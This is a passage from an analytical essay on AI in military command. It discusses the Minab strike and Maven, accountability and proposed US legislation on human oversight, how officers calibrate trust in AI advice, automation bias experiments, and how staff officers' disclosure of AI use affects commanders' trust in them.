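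Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The addition suggests that the gap investigators described was real, though it does not show that it caused this strike.

It is still unclear what part AI played in the strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that used Anthropic's Claude model. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an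 end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but it was still unpublished on 23 October. Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion when he said a human made the final call, and even if he is right, that identifies only who had formal authority.

If the reports about the data are right, Minab also exposes a weakness in Aghion and Tirole's model. In the model, two uninformed parties do nothing because they know they are uninformed. The people who approved this target apparently believed they knew what it was. An old database entry in effect determined the decision, and the note that could have corrected it was in a system they did not see, like the record of the collapsed culvert in the logistics section's spreadsheet.

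On 16 September, a hearing in Washington helped bring the Minab strike back to public attention. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene. Calculations of review time support that warning in general, but it is not evidence of how long anyone looked at the Minab target.

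A day later, Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that experts commissioned by the UN's main human rights body had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that this strike and one other were war crimes. This formal finding rests on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's, and it concerns what the United States did, whichever tools it used.

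### When advice works like an order

An agent that influences what a colonel approves also influences what everyone below the colonel has to do. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to have much more influence than this. The centaur, the image of human-machine fighting that Wood also found inadequate, has a human head on an animal's body. Sparrow and Henschke think a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, is often the better comparison because they expect machines to do the thinking and people to do the physical work.

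They argue that an officer is easier to replace than the soldier who loads the gun, because software already ranks targets and plans routes well, whereas robots struggle with mud, forests and heavy ammunition. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way. Software chooses the storage locations that save the most time, and workers could not find the goods without handheld devices that direct them.

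Once an AI system has proved generally reliable, a soldier who ignores its warning puts comrades at risk. Sparrow and Henschke argue that its advice will eventually have the psychological force of an order, and perhaps the normative and institutional force as well. They suspect that this has already happened with some automated air defence guns, whose operators must authorise each engagement but are unlikely to contradict the machine.

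An institution could take that last step without meaning to. Suppose a headquarters requires a written justification from any officer who rejects the agent's plan, but not from one who accepts it. If a rejected plan turns out to have been better, there is a record of who rejected it. Most officers would soon learn to avoid that risk by agreeing with the agent, even though nobody had given it any authority.

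Sparrow and Henschke take the moral case for minotaurs seriously. Machine direction could reduce deaths from friendly fire and expose soldiers to less danger, and a country fighting for a just cause has strong reasons to want the more effective force. But they also object, first, on the basis of Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never be treated merely as tools. A machine can hardly respect the free will of those it sends into danger. Their second objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that being subject to arbitrary power makes a person unfree. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because a machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

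They also see a difficulty with both objections, since human generals send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes too, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. They still sense that something would be wrong with giving a machine that power, and they do not claim to have resolved the conflict.

The argument that reliable advice should be binding is persuasive where the machine knows more than the staff. It fits the calculation on overrides, in which an ordinary reviewer makes a very accurate agent's results worse. But Sparrow and Henschke assume that the machine has the better view because it combines many sensors. At the river crossing, the officers knew the three facts that mattered, and a staff that treated the agent's advice as an order would have crossed at the wrong place. Armies adopted mission command because knowledge is often spread out in this way.

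Who is in charge also depends on which part of the organization one looks at. Sparrow and Henschke note that an AI squad leader might itself be under human officers. In the brigade, the colonel sets the agent's aim, but the agent chooses the truck driver's route and the colonel signs it without reading it. The headquarters therefore looks like a centaur, with a human directing the machine, while the convoy looks like a minotaur, with the machine directing a human.

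### Who answers for the result

Parents whose child died on a machine's orders may want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke expect a human further up the chain of command to be held responsible, legally if not morally.

According to Just Security's analysis, states remain responsible under existing law for what their forces do, individuals can still face criminal charges, and command responsibility still applies. Under that doctrine, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Using an AI system does not release anyone from these duties, but it can make the facts harder to establish. Bad data, a wrong output, a careless operator and weak supervision may all contribute to the same death, and investigators may not be able to reconstruct how the system reached its recommendation.

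Many people could have been involved at Minab. Somebody kept the old database entry, and somebody failed to connect the system that held the analyst's note. Officials cut the civilian-harm team, commanders set the pace, and a reviewer presumably approved the target. Palantir has said it was not responsible for the data. The reviewer is the easiest to blame because the approval is a single recorded act close to the harm.

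How fair that would be depends on what the reviewer could have found out. According to the Asser Institute's legal analysis, the failure to take precautions was so plain that it would be hard to deny that the people selecting the target had at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. Semafor's report supports a more lenient judgment, since reviewers with old information had little cause for suspicion. The disagreement is about whether the reviewers had the duty, the time and the means to look at newer images, which were publicly available and showed a wall and a separate entrance.

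Whoever sets the time limits and staffing for a review has effective authority over how well proposals can be checked, even though the reviewers have formal authority over each one. In the invented targeting cell, a reviewer who passes a bad proposal after six minutes has made a mistake, but assigning five reviewers to check 600 proposals, when the work needed 17, made such mistakes very likely. An inquiry that examines only the approval will miss the person who made that assignment.

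### What the rules require

The Pentagon's existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, was not written for planning staffs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Without the extension, a directive meant to protect human judgment largely does not cover an agent that decides which crossing sites a colonel sees.

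The rule is also vague. ARI (2026), a campaign group, complained in a letter to the congressional defence committees that the directive leaves "appropriate levels" undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time without a vote in Congress. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said officials can also waive or reinterpret it. If the policy doesn't define "appropriate", a six-minute look and a 20-minute check can both satisfy it. A flexible standard does have some merit, since a missile heading for a ship leaves less time for judgment than a planned strike on a building.

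The bill that Axios describes would require human oversight by law, except in missile defence. For its first five years, it would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is a more useful safeguard than another signature because it gives the person approving a target a way to learn more about it. It might not have saved the school at Minab, because the official database, which was also a non-AI source, listed the site as military. A second source helps only if it is independent and recent, and every such check takes reviewers' time.

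Senators introduced more bills in May and June. Just Security compared them and found that nearly all require some form of human control and that none fully defines it. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Adam Schiff's would require weapon systems to distinguish what the human did from what the machine did, which would help investigators. Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that systems used to apply force make no more errors than trained operators.

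That last test is sensible for choosing a tool, but it doesn't settle who has authority. A system that makes fewer errors than people can still decide most cases in effect, and this becomes more likely as it performs better. The bills also barely specify how much time, information and independence reviewers need. ARI asked Congress to ensure that an operator has "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" before approving a target. Congress could make this measurable by requiring the armed forces to record how long each review takes and how often reviewers refuse approval.

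Congress has the same problem as the colonel. It has formal authority over the rules for the armed forces, but NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the leaders of the responsible House committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. According to Good Morning America (2026), Gillibrand told the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, at a hearing that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. Legislators who lack this information can withhold money until they get an answer, just as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior withholds approval when a proposal might be harmful.

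## How far to trust the machine

In the hypothetical targeting cell, five reviewers can properly check 180 of the agent's 600 proposals. They must either delay the other 420 or rely on the agent. The colonel at the river has a similar problem, because 40 minutes is not enough time to check everything behind a recommendation. Whether they should rely on the agent depends on how well it does the task, which people easily confuse with how much they trust it.

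### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's much-cited review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as the colonel crossing where the planning agent recommends. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and here it means how well the agent actually does the task.

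Trust only partly determines whether officers rely on an AI agent. An officer may trust the agent but plan by hand because setting it up takes too long. Another may distrust it but still use its plan because the colonel wants one in ten minutes. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve such systems without trusting them. The large user numbers for GenAI.mil are therefore evidence that people rely on the platform, but they don't show that those people trust it or should.

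Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little, which researchers call misuse and disuse. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

### Can anyone trust a machine that has no motives?

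Traditionally, trusting someone means believing in their competence and their goodwill. The engineer at the river might fail the colonel by not knowing that the bank was soft, or by hiding it to avoid extra work, but only hiding it would be a betrayal. If an AI agent has no motives, it can fail the colonel but cannot betray anyone. Some writers therefore reject the word "trust" for machines, according to Balis and O'Neill, who cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. She argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. Balis and O'Neill still use the word, but for them trust requires only positive expectations of how a system will behave, not beliefs about its motives.

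Wood draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish performance trust (the belief that something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (the belief that it is sincere and ethical). People mostly judge machines on performance, but Wood thinks moral trust matters too. A targeting system might hit vehicles very reliably but take no account of nearby civilians. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. Peacekeepers could reasonably distrust a drone that a unit in a conventional war trusts completely.

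A sceptic can accept all of this and say that the moral trust is placed in the designers. That seems right, and it means that an officer working with an agent loses the benefit of a colleague's goodwill. A logistics officer who wants the brigade to succeed will mention the collapsed culvert even if nobody asks about roads. With an agent, someone has to find out what its makers and users set it up to look for. Officers can still calibrate how far they depend on the agent by comparing its advice with the results, whether the right word is "trust" or "reliance".

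### What to do with a recommendation marked 85%

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Suppose the agent gives an 85% chance that the site it recommends is the better one, but over many crossings these recommendations are right only 65% of the time. An officer who takes the figure at face value expects three wrong recommendations in 20, but about seven will be wrong. A well-calibrated officer reads the figure as 65%. That is still better than a coin toss, so the officer keeps listening to the agent but needs less contrary evidence to go against it.

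The drone report shows the difference this makes. Suppose the two sites look equally good before the agent makes its recommendation, and the agent hasn't seen the report. Suppose also that such a report is three times as likely to arrive when the south is the better site as when the north is. The report then divides the odds on the north by three. A true 85% means odds of 5.67 to 1, which fall to 1.89 to 1, or a 65% chance. A true 65% means odds of 1.86 to 1, which fall to 0.62 to 1, or a 38% chance. The table adds a weaker report, which is one and a half times as likely to arrive when the south is better.

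| How the officer treats "85%" | Chance that north is better: no report | Weak report | Strong report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 85% | 79% | 65% |
| Reads it as 65%, the agent's real record | 65% | 55% | 38% |
| Ignores it | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The well-calibrated officer crosses in the north after a weak warning and in the south after a strong one. The officer who believes the 85% crosses in the north even after the strong warning, and the officer who ignores the agent gives up the northern crossing even after the weak one.

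An agent's average accuracy can mislead even when the figure is correct. If the agent is right 85% of the time on dry ground and 45% after heavy rain, and half of all crossings follow heavy rain, it is right 65% of the time overall. An officer who relies on that figure in all conditions will trust the agent too little on dry ground and too much after heavy rain. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust reflects such differences in capability. They use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions, such as timing a route and judging an enemy's plans.

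A real system's confidence can be much less accurate than the invented agent's. Balis and O'Neill cite a 2021 report on an Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time when its confidence suggested 90%.

### Why experience corrects trust slowly

An officer has to see outcomes to learn that an agent reporting 85% confidence is right only 65% of the time, and ten crossings are too few. An agent that is right 65% of the time has a 26% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, which would look like a good record for an 85% agent. An agent that is right 85% of the time has an 18% chance of getting seven or fewer right. Reducing both risks to about 5% takes roughly 50 crossings, and a brigade commander is unlikely to see nearly that many under fire.

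Balis and O'Neill contrast armed forces with finance, where frequent trades keep testing an algorithm's decisions. Military operations are rare, and their results arrive late and depend on many things besides the algorithm's decisions.

A headquarters can gather outcomes faster by pooling records from many brigades and by running exercises, though an exercise only approximates a war. It can also check the agent's reports on the headquarters' own forces, such as fuel stocks, every day. Balis and O'Neill point out that such facts are the easiest to verify and an adversary's intentions are the hardest. An officer who has seen the agent report fuel stocks correctly a hundred times may well trust its predictions about the enemy more too, even though the officer still knows little about how accurate those predictions are.

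### Do the five trust points multiply?

Balis and O’Neill identify five "trust points" at which people need an appropriate level of trust:

- *Deployment:* whether society, the armed forces and the individual user accept AI for this purpose.
- *Data:* whether the inputs are good enough, such as the agent's map of the roads to the northern site.
- *Process:* how the system, and the people working around it, turn those inputs into a result.
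- *Output:* whether the recommendation itself deserves belief.
- *Organisation:* whether the headquarters has the structure, roles and checks to use AI well.

They say that trust at the five points multiplies, so zero trust at any one point makes overall trust zero. They give no numbers, but if trust ran from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 at every point would leave only 0.33 overall.

Deployment does work as a veto. If the colonel will not accept AI for choosing a crossing site, good data make no difference. The claim is weaker for data and process, because people can sometimes check a result without trusting how the system reached it. If the engineer drives to the southern site and confirms that the bank will hold tanks, the agent's poor data on that bank no longer matter.

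One of Balis and O'Neill's own examples also counts against strict multiplication. French paratroopers lost confidence when their army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. Balis and O'Neill treat this as trust in a process that comes from trust in a person. But the jump also tested the machine's work, with the supervisor's own safety at stake, and the paratroopers did not need to understand the machine. Elsewhere, Balis and O'Neill allow that rigorous testing may be enough to justify using systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

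Multiplication can also count the same weakness twice. If bad data is one reason the planning agent is right only 65% of the time, an officer who lowers that figure again for bad data will trust the agent too little.

Adding scores has the opposite fault, because high scores can make up for a zero. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force fellow's paper, proposes a weighted assessment of the character, competence and control of language models for military use. If the three had equal weights, an assumption made here for illustration, a model with full marks for character and competence and none for control would score 67%, though a commander would have good reason to refuse a system that nobody could control. Balis and O'Neill's five points are more useful as a checklist. A zero for data or process should make the staff ask whether anyone can check the output independently. If nobody can,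 the staff should not rely on it.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Both can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. The operators' organisation had made the automated settings the default. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

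In a 2022 survey experiment, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received an answer from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could switch to it. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

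People with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But changing the answer was often correct, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how well they judged it. The 16% estimate also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

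The same task later produced some of the best evidence on future officers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
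| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the civilians, yet followed its wrong advice less than half as often. This illustrates why a trust questionnaire cannot replace observing what people do. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

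It is less clear why the cadets did better. The civilians scored close to chance in practice, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject a second opinion. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely known. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it.

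Their figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. They count 718 of 1,592 civilian trials as rejections of correct advice. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, people rejected it about 90% of the time. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The similar figures for the two groups are therefore weak evidence of how often either group turned down advice that would have helped.

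Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a label that did not predict accuracy. A vendor's claim that its agent is "battle-tested" could have the same effect.

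The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system did not show it, may matter more to a planning staff. The colonel who never hears about the option of waiting for bridging equipment makes this kind of error, even without accepting any false statements.

### What senior officers say they would trust

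In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior officers, most of them aged 36 to 55, at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The scenarios varied nine features at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

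Expected civilian deaths affected officers' trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 over no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Which other countries had adopted the technology made no clear difference, although officers might have been expected to trust AI more if China was using it too.

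These answers fit Wood's view that people judge military AI on moral grounds as well as performance. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because the scenarios told officers the casualties and the contribution to the mission, which a real commander has to estimate in advance. The scenarios described military technology on ground, air or space platforms, mostly for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but an officer might judge an agent that drafts plans differently.

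One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." This is compatible with well-calibrated trust if the officer means always keeping some check on the system, but not if no evidence would change the officer's level of trust.

### Trust that rises during an exercise

The Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments came closer to daily staff work because military operators used working AI tools. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the tools sometimes produced false output. Operators in DASH 3 still trusted the tools more as the experiment went on.

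That rise does not show better calibration. Suppose a tool proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. At the start of the week, a crew accepts 60% of each group, or 48 sound plans and 12 flawed ones. By the end, it accepts 80% of each, or 64 sound plans and 16 flawed ones. The crew trusts the tool more and uses more sound plans, but it is no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

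The best tool in DASH 3 produced very few unworkable options, so operators may have been right to trust it more. Without scores for the other tools, we can't tell whether operators came to trust the good tools more and the bad ones less. Data on how often crews accepted flawed options and refused sound ones, early and late in the experiment, would help.

There is still very little evidence of this kind on officers working with language-model agents. Kahn's cadets received fixed advice, and nobody counted the errors that officers missed at Fort Polk. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models trust in a simulated planning cell that weighs civilian harm against military advantage. In the simulation, trust grows for the first 30 minutes and then collapses because the situation is so uncertain. The study had no human participants, so this result follows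 from the chosen equations and cannot show how officers would behave.

### What might improve calibration

General education about AI is the most obvious remedy, but its effect is uncertain. A short introductory course could move officers from caution to overreliance if Horowitz and Kahn's curve describes how individuals change as they learn. But the curve compares different people at one time, so it does not show that a course would have that effect.

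Practice at the task itself may matter as much. People who did better in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds were less likely to switch, though some of them may have been rejecting good advice. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argues in a commentary for the Modern War Institute that an agent's user rarely has enough expertise to audit its output. He adds that inexperienced leaders may defer to it more than veterans do. This is a reason for officers to keep planning some operations without the agent, so that they have their own standard for judging it.

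Evidence on screen design is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a system's output and check it independently. Labels alone may be less effective. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a small study that presented drones as different types. This could have helped pilots keep trusting the reliable ones, but it made no apparent difference to their attitudes or behaviour. Lyons, one of the researchers, thought the scenario might not have given the pilots enough need to tell the drones apart.

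The civilian experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* found that people work better with an AI whose confidence is informative. A planning agent's screen could therefore show its record next to its confidence, for example, "Of the last 40 recommendations marked about 85%, 26 (65%) were right." This would require enough scored exercises to supply the 40 cases, and a new count whenever the model changed.

Organisers of exercises could also plant errors in the agent's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people commit more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But planting only errors would reward officers for refusing everything unusual. Exercises should also include sound advice that looks wrong at first, such as the staff college's surprising wargame result, so that officers practise accepting the agent's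 advice when it is right.

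## Trust between commanders and staff who use AI

Most of what an AI agent produces reaches the commander through officers who asked for it, edited it and put their names to it, so the commander has to judge those officers as well as the agent. Mission command, which leaves subordinates free to choose how to do a job, depends on the commander's judgement of them, and AI can weaken the evidence for that judgement. The controlled experiments on this subject were all done in civilian settings, and the military evidence consists of officers' accounts of exercises.

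### What a commander learns from a subordinate's work

The U.S. Army's mission command manual, *ADP 6-0*, tells commanders to keep assessing their subordinates' competence and to delegate more to those who have shown it. It says that trust comes from shared experience and that there are few shortcuts to gaining it.

Written work is part of that experience. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman about what he wanted done against General Johnston's Confederate army. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, explained how he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops elsewhere. The manual cites the letters as an example of shared understanding, because Grant could tell from the reply that Sherman had understood his intent.

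A commander can learn about competence, effort and ownership from such a reply. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally. A logistics officer who owns the fuel plan will check the road again after handing the plan in, without being ordered to. The colonel cannot supervise work like that and has to trust the officer to do it.

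### Polished drafts

In a hypothetical example, half of a colonel's new officers are strong planners and half are weak. Without help, the strong ones write a clear estimate (a staff section's assessment of its part of the problem) 90% of the time, and the weak ones 30%. With an AI agent, the rates rise to 98% and 90%.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that are clear | 60% | 94% |
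| Chance that the author of a clear estimate is strong | 75% | 52% |
| Chance that the author of a poor estimate is strong | 13% | 17% |

When staff officers use AI, the colonel gets better estimates but learns almost nothing about an officer's ability from a clear one. A poor estimate still suggests a weak planner, but few estimates are poor. The colonel can recover most of the lost information by asking a question the officer has not prepared for. If strong planners answer well 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, a good answer raises the probability that the officer is a strong planner from 52% to 77%.

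*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an exercise at the US Army's staff college in which 61 students acted as a division staff and one medical service officer played the corps headquarters above them. The officer had little experience of targeting or intelligence collection but used an AI system to issue damage reports, intelligence updates and guidance. Summaries averaged 20 pages, though they had rarely exceeded three in earlier years. The article lists a non-specialist's ability to produce such material as a benefit, but also warns of "voluminous but shallow" products. It reports no independent assessment of their quality, and the students would have struggled to tell from the text how little the officer knew about targeting.

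Officers may also be most inclined to use AI for subjects they know little about. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report on exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college where a few students had a language model. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing a logistics or information planner. That is a sensible way to use a reference tool, but it means officers can produce fluent drafts without the knowledge they need to spot the mistakes.

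An AI tool can imitate a commander's preferences. From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7* praises a tool for making planning in a command post exercise "more aligned with how the commander expects staff work to be done". A commander who reads a draft in a familiar style might credit its author with an understanding that came from the tool's settings.

### What happens when people admit to using AI

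An officer could tell a commander how much of a draft came from an agent, but this may reduce the commander's trust in the officer. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged supervisors, subordinates, professors and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI. Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Trust fell most when a third party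 exposed the AI use.

According to Glessmer (2025), who quotes the paper, participants trusted an autonomous AI more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. A colonel who reacted this way would give an agent's estimate less weight after an officer had checked it.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar effect when they showed 547 people a message and varied who had supposedly written it. They report an "AI penalty" both for messages described as written entirely by AI and for those described as written by a person with its help.

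Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), studied why people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The first group also found the director less typical, less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice something unusual and then begin to doubt the person's effort and sincerity, though they acknowledge the experiment cannot establish that order.

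These results probably overstate the loss of trust in a headquarters. Participants were judging strangers, whereas a colonel may have worked with a staff officer for months. Sincerity also matters more in a dismissal letter than in a fuel estimate. By Schilke and Reimann's reasoning, the loss should shrink as AI use becomes routine, and more than half of the department's personnel have already used GenAI.mil.

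Calling the loss of trust a penalty also assumes that people deserved the higher trust they get when they don't disclose. Readers who weren't told about ChatGPT presumably thought the director wrote the letter himself or herself. If a colonel has been crediting an officer with work that an agent did, disclosure corrects that mistake. The loss of trust is unfair when the officer also loses credit for checking the draft, or when colleagues who hide the same use keep the colonel's trust.

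EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work* notes that many users are wary of disclosing their AI use, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an officer loses 10 points of the colonel's trust by disclosing AI use and 25 by being caught hiding it. An officer who cares only about those points will hide it if the chance of being caught is below 10/25, or 40%. If the colonel treats AI use as normal, so that an officer who discloses it loses only 2 points, the officer will hide it only if that chance is below 8%. The colonel could also try to catch more people, but would have to spend time investigating the staff.

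### Blaming the agent

Suppose a brigade's fuel trucks arrive an hour late because an AI agent assumed the road was dry. The logistics officer could truthfully tell the colonel that the agent got the time wrong. But if the officer says, "The agent assumed the road was dry, and I didn't check," the colonel also learns which check to add and who will make it.

Under *ADP 6-0*, subordinates are accountable to the commander for how they use delegated authority, with or without software, which leaves them little room to justify a decision by saying that the machine approved it. In the Army War College wargame, a player defended a plan by telling teammates, "The machine said it was okay," when the team should already have taken responsibility for the plan.

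Civilian evidence on blame is mixed. Managers in the organisation-chart experiment assigned some of their own accountability to an AI "employee", but only if their organisations already listed AI agents as employees. In the cooperation game described in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), most people who had a teammate labelled as AI said they would not blame it for failures. They also saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, which may explain why the two results differ.

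Commanders can misuse blame. A colonel might demand an estimate from a staff officer in 20 minutes, knowing that only an agent can write it that fast, and then punish the officer for an error that would have taken an hour to find. Other officers will conclude that the colonel won't back them when they take a risk, and they will take fewer.

### Speaking up against the machine

There is no clear evidence that adding AI generally damages relations within a team. In the cooperation game, ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion did not differ significantly between groups with and without a teammate labelled as AI. Chapa and Cantu found that students often settled questions by talking to one another instead of using the tool. However, *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that civilians spoke less often and more briefly in teams that included an AI. A control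 task gives people less to discuss than a plan does, so this result may not apply to a staff.

Differences in rank matter more clearly. In their civilian experiment with seniors and juniors, Lee and colleagues measured participants' psychological safety (the sense that they could speak up or admit a mistake without suffering for it) and how marginalised they felt.

| Average score | No AI | AI posts counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's private messages |
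|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, juniors | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Safety, seniors | 5.78 | 6.17 | 5.81 |
| Marginalisation, juniors | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Marginalisation, seniors | 1.68 | 1.39 | 1.86 |

Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI and their scores varied widely, so the differences between versions are uncertain, but the gap between ranks is large throughout. When the AI posted counterarguments, the average safety score rose for seniors but not for juniors. A colonel who judges the mood of a meeting by how comfortable the senior officers seem could easily misjudge how free a lieutenant feels to object.

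Suppose the planning agent recommends the northern crossing and the colonel nods. The agent has no rank, but if the engineer then says in front of everyone that it is wrong, the engineer is also contradicting the colonel.

The engineer's incentives depend on how the colonel treats mistakes. Suppose the engineer is 62% sure that the south is better and expects no blame for staying silent, since the agent recommended the north. If a correct objection gains the engineer one point of the colonel's trust and a mistaken one loses three, speaking up has an expected value of 0.62 − 3 × 0.38 = −0.52 points. An engineer who thinks only of reputation will say nothing, although the brigade needs to hear the objection. Speaking up has a positive expected value only if a mistaken objection loses less than about 1.6 times as much trust as a correct one gains.

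The colonel can improve those odds by asking what the engineer knows that the agent did not. "A patrol found the exit bank soft this morning" is a useful answer even if the north turns out to be the better site, and the colonel can give credit for it at once. If the engineer has no such fact and just dislikes the software, the colonel will learn that too. *ADP 6-0* asks commanders to let people share views that contradict those of higher rank "without fear of reproach", and a colonel who wants this would do better to hear the staff before nodding.

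### When the commander can see everything

A commander who can see every truck and platoon live may start directing them. Hofstetter, Geller and Gerster, in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command*, warn that an AI-enabled "omniscient operational picture" could tempt senior leaders to micromanage. They cite the French Army's observation that some centralising digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative. An article from the Department of War's special operations school explains the urge to intervene as "part curiosity, part hubris".

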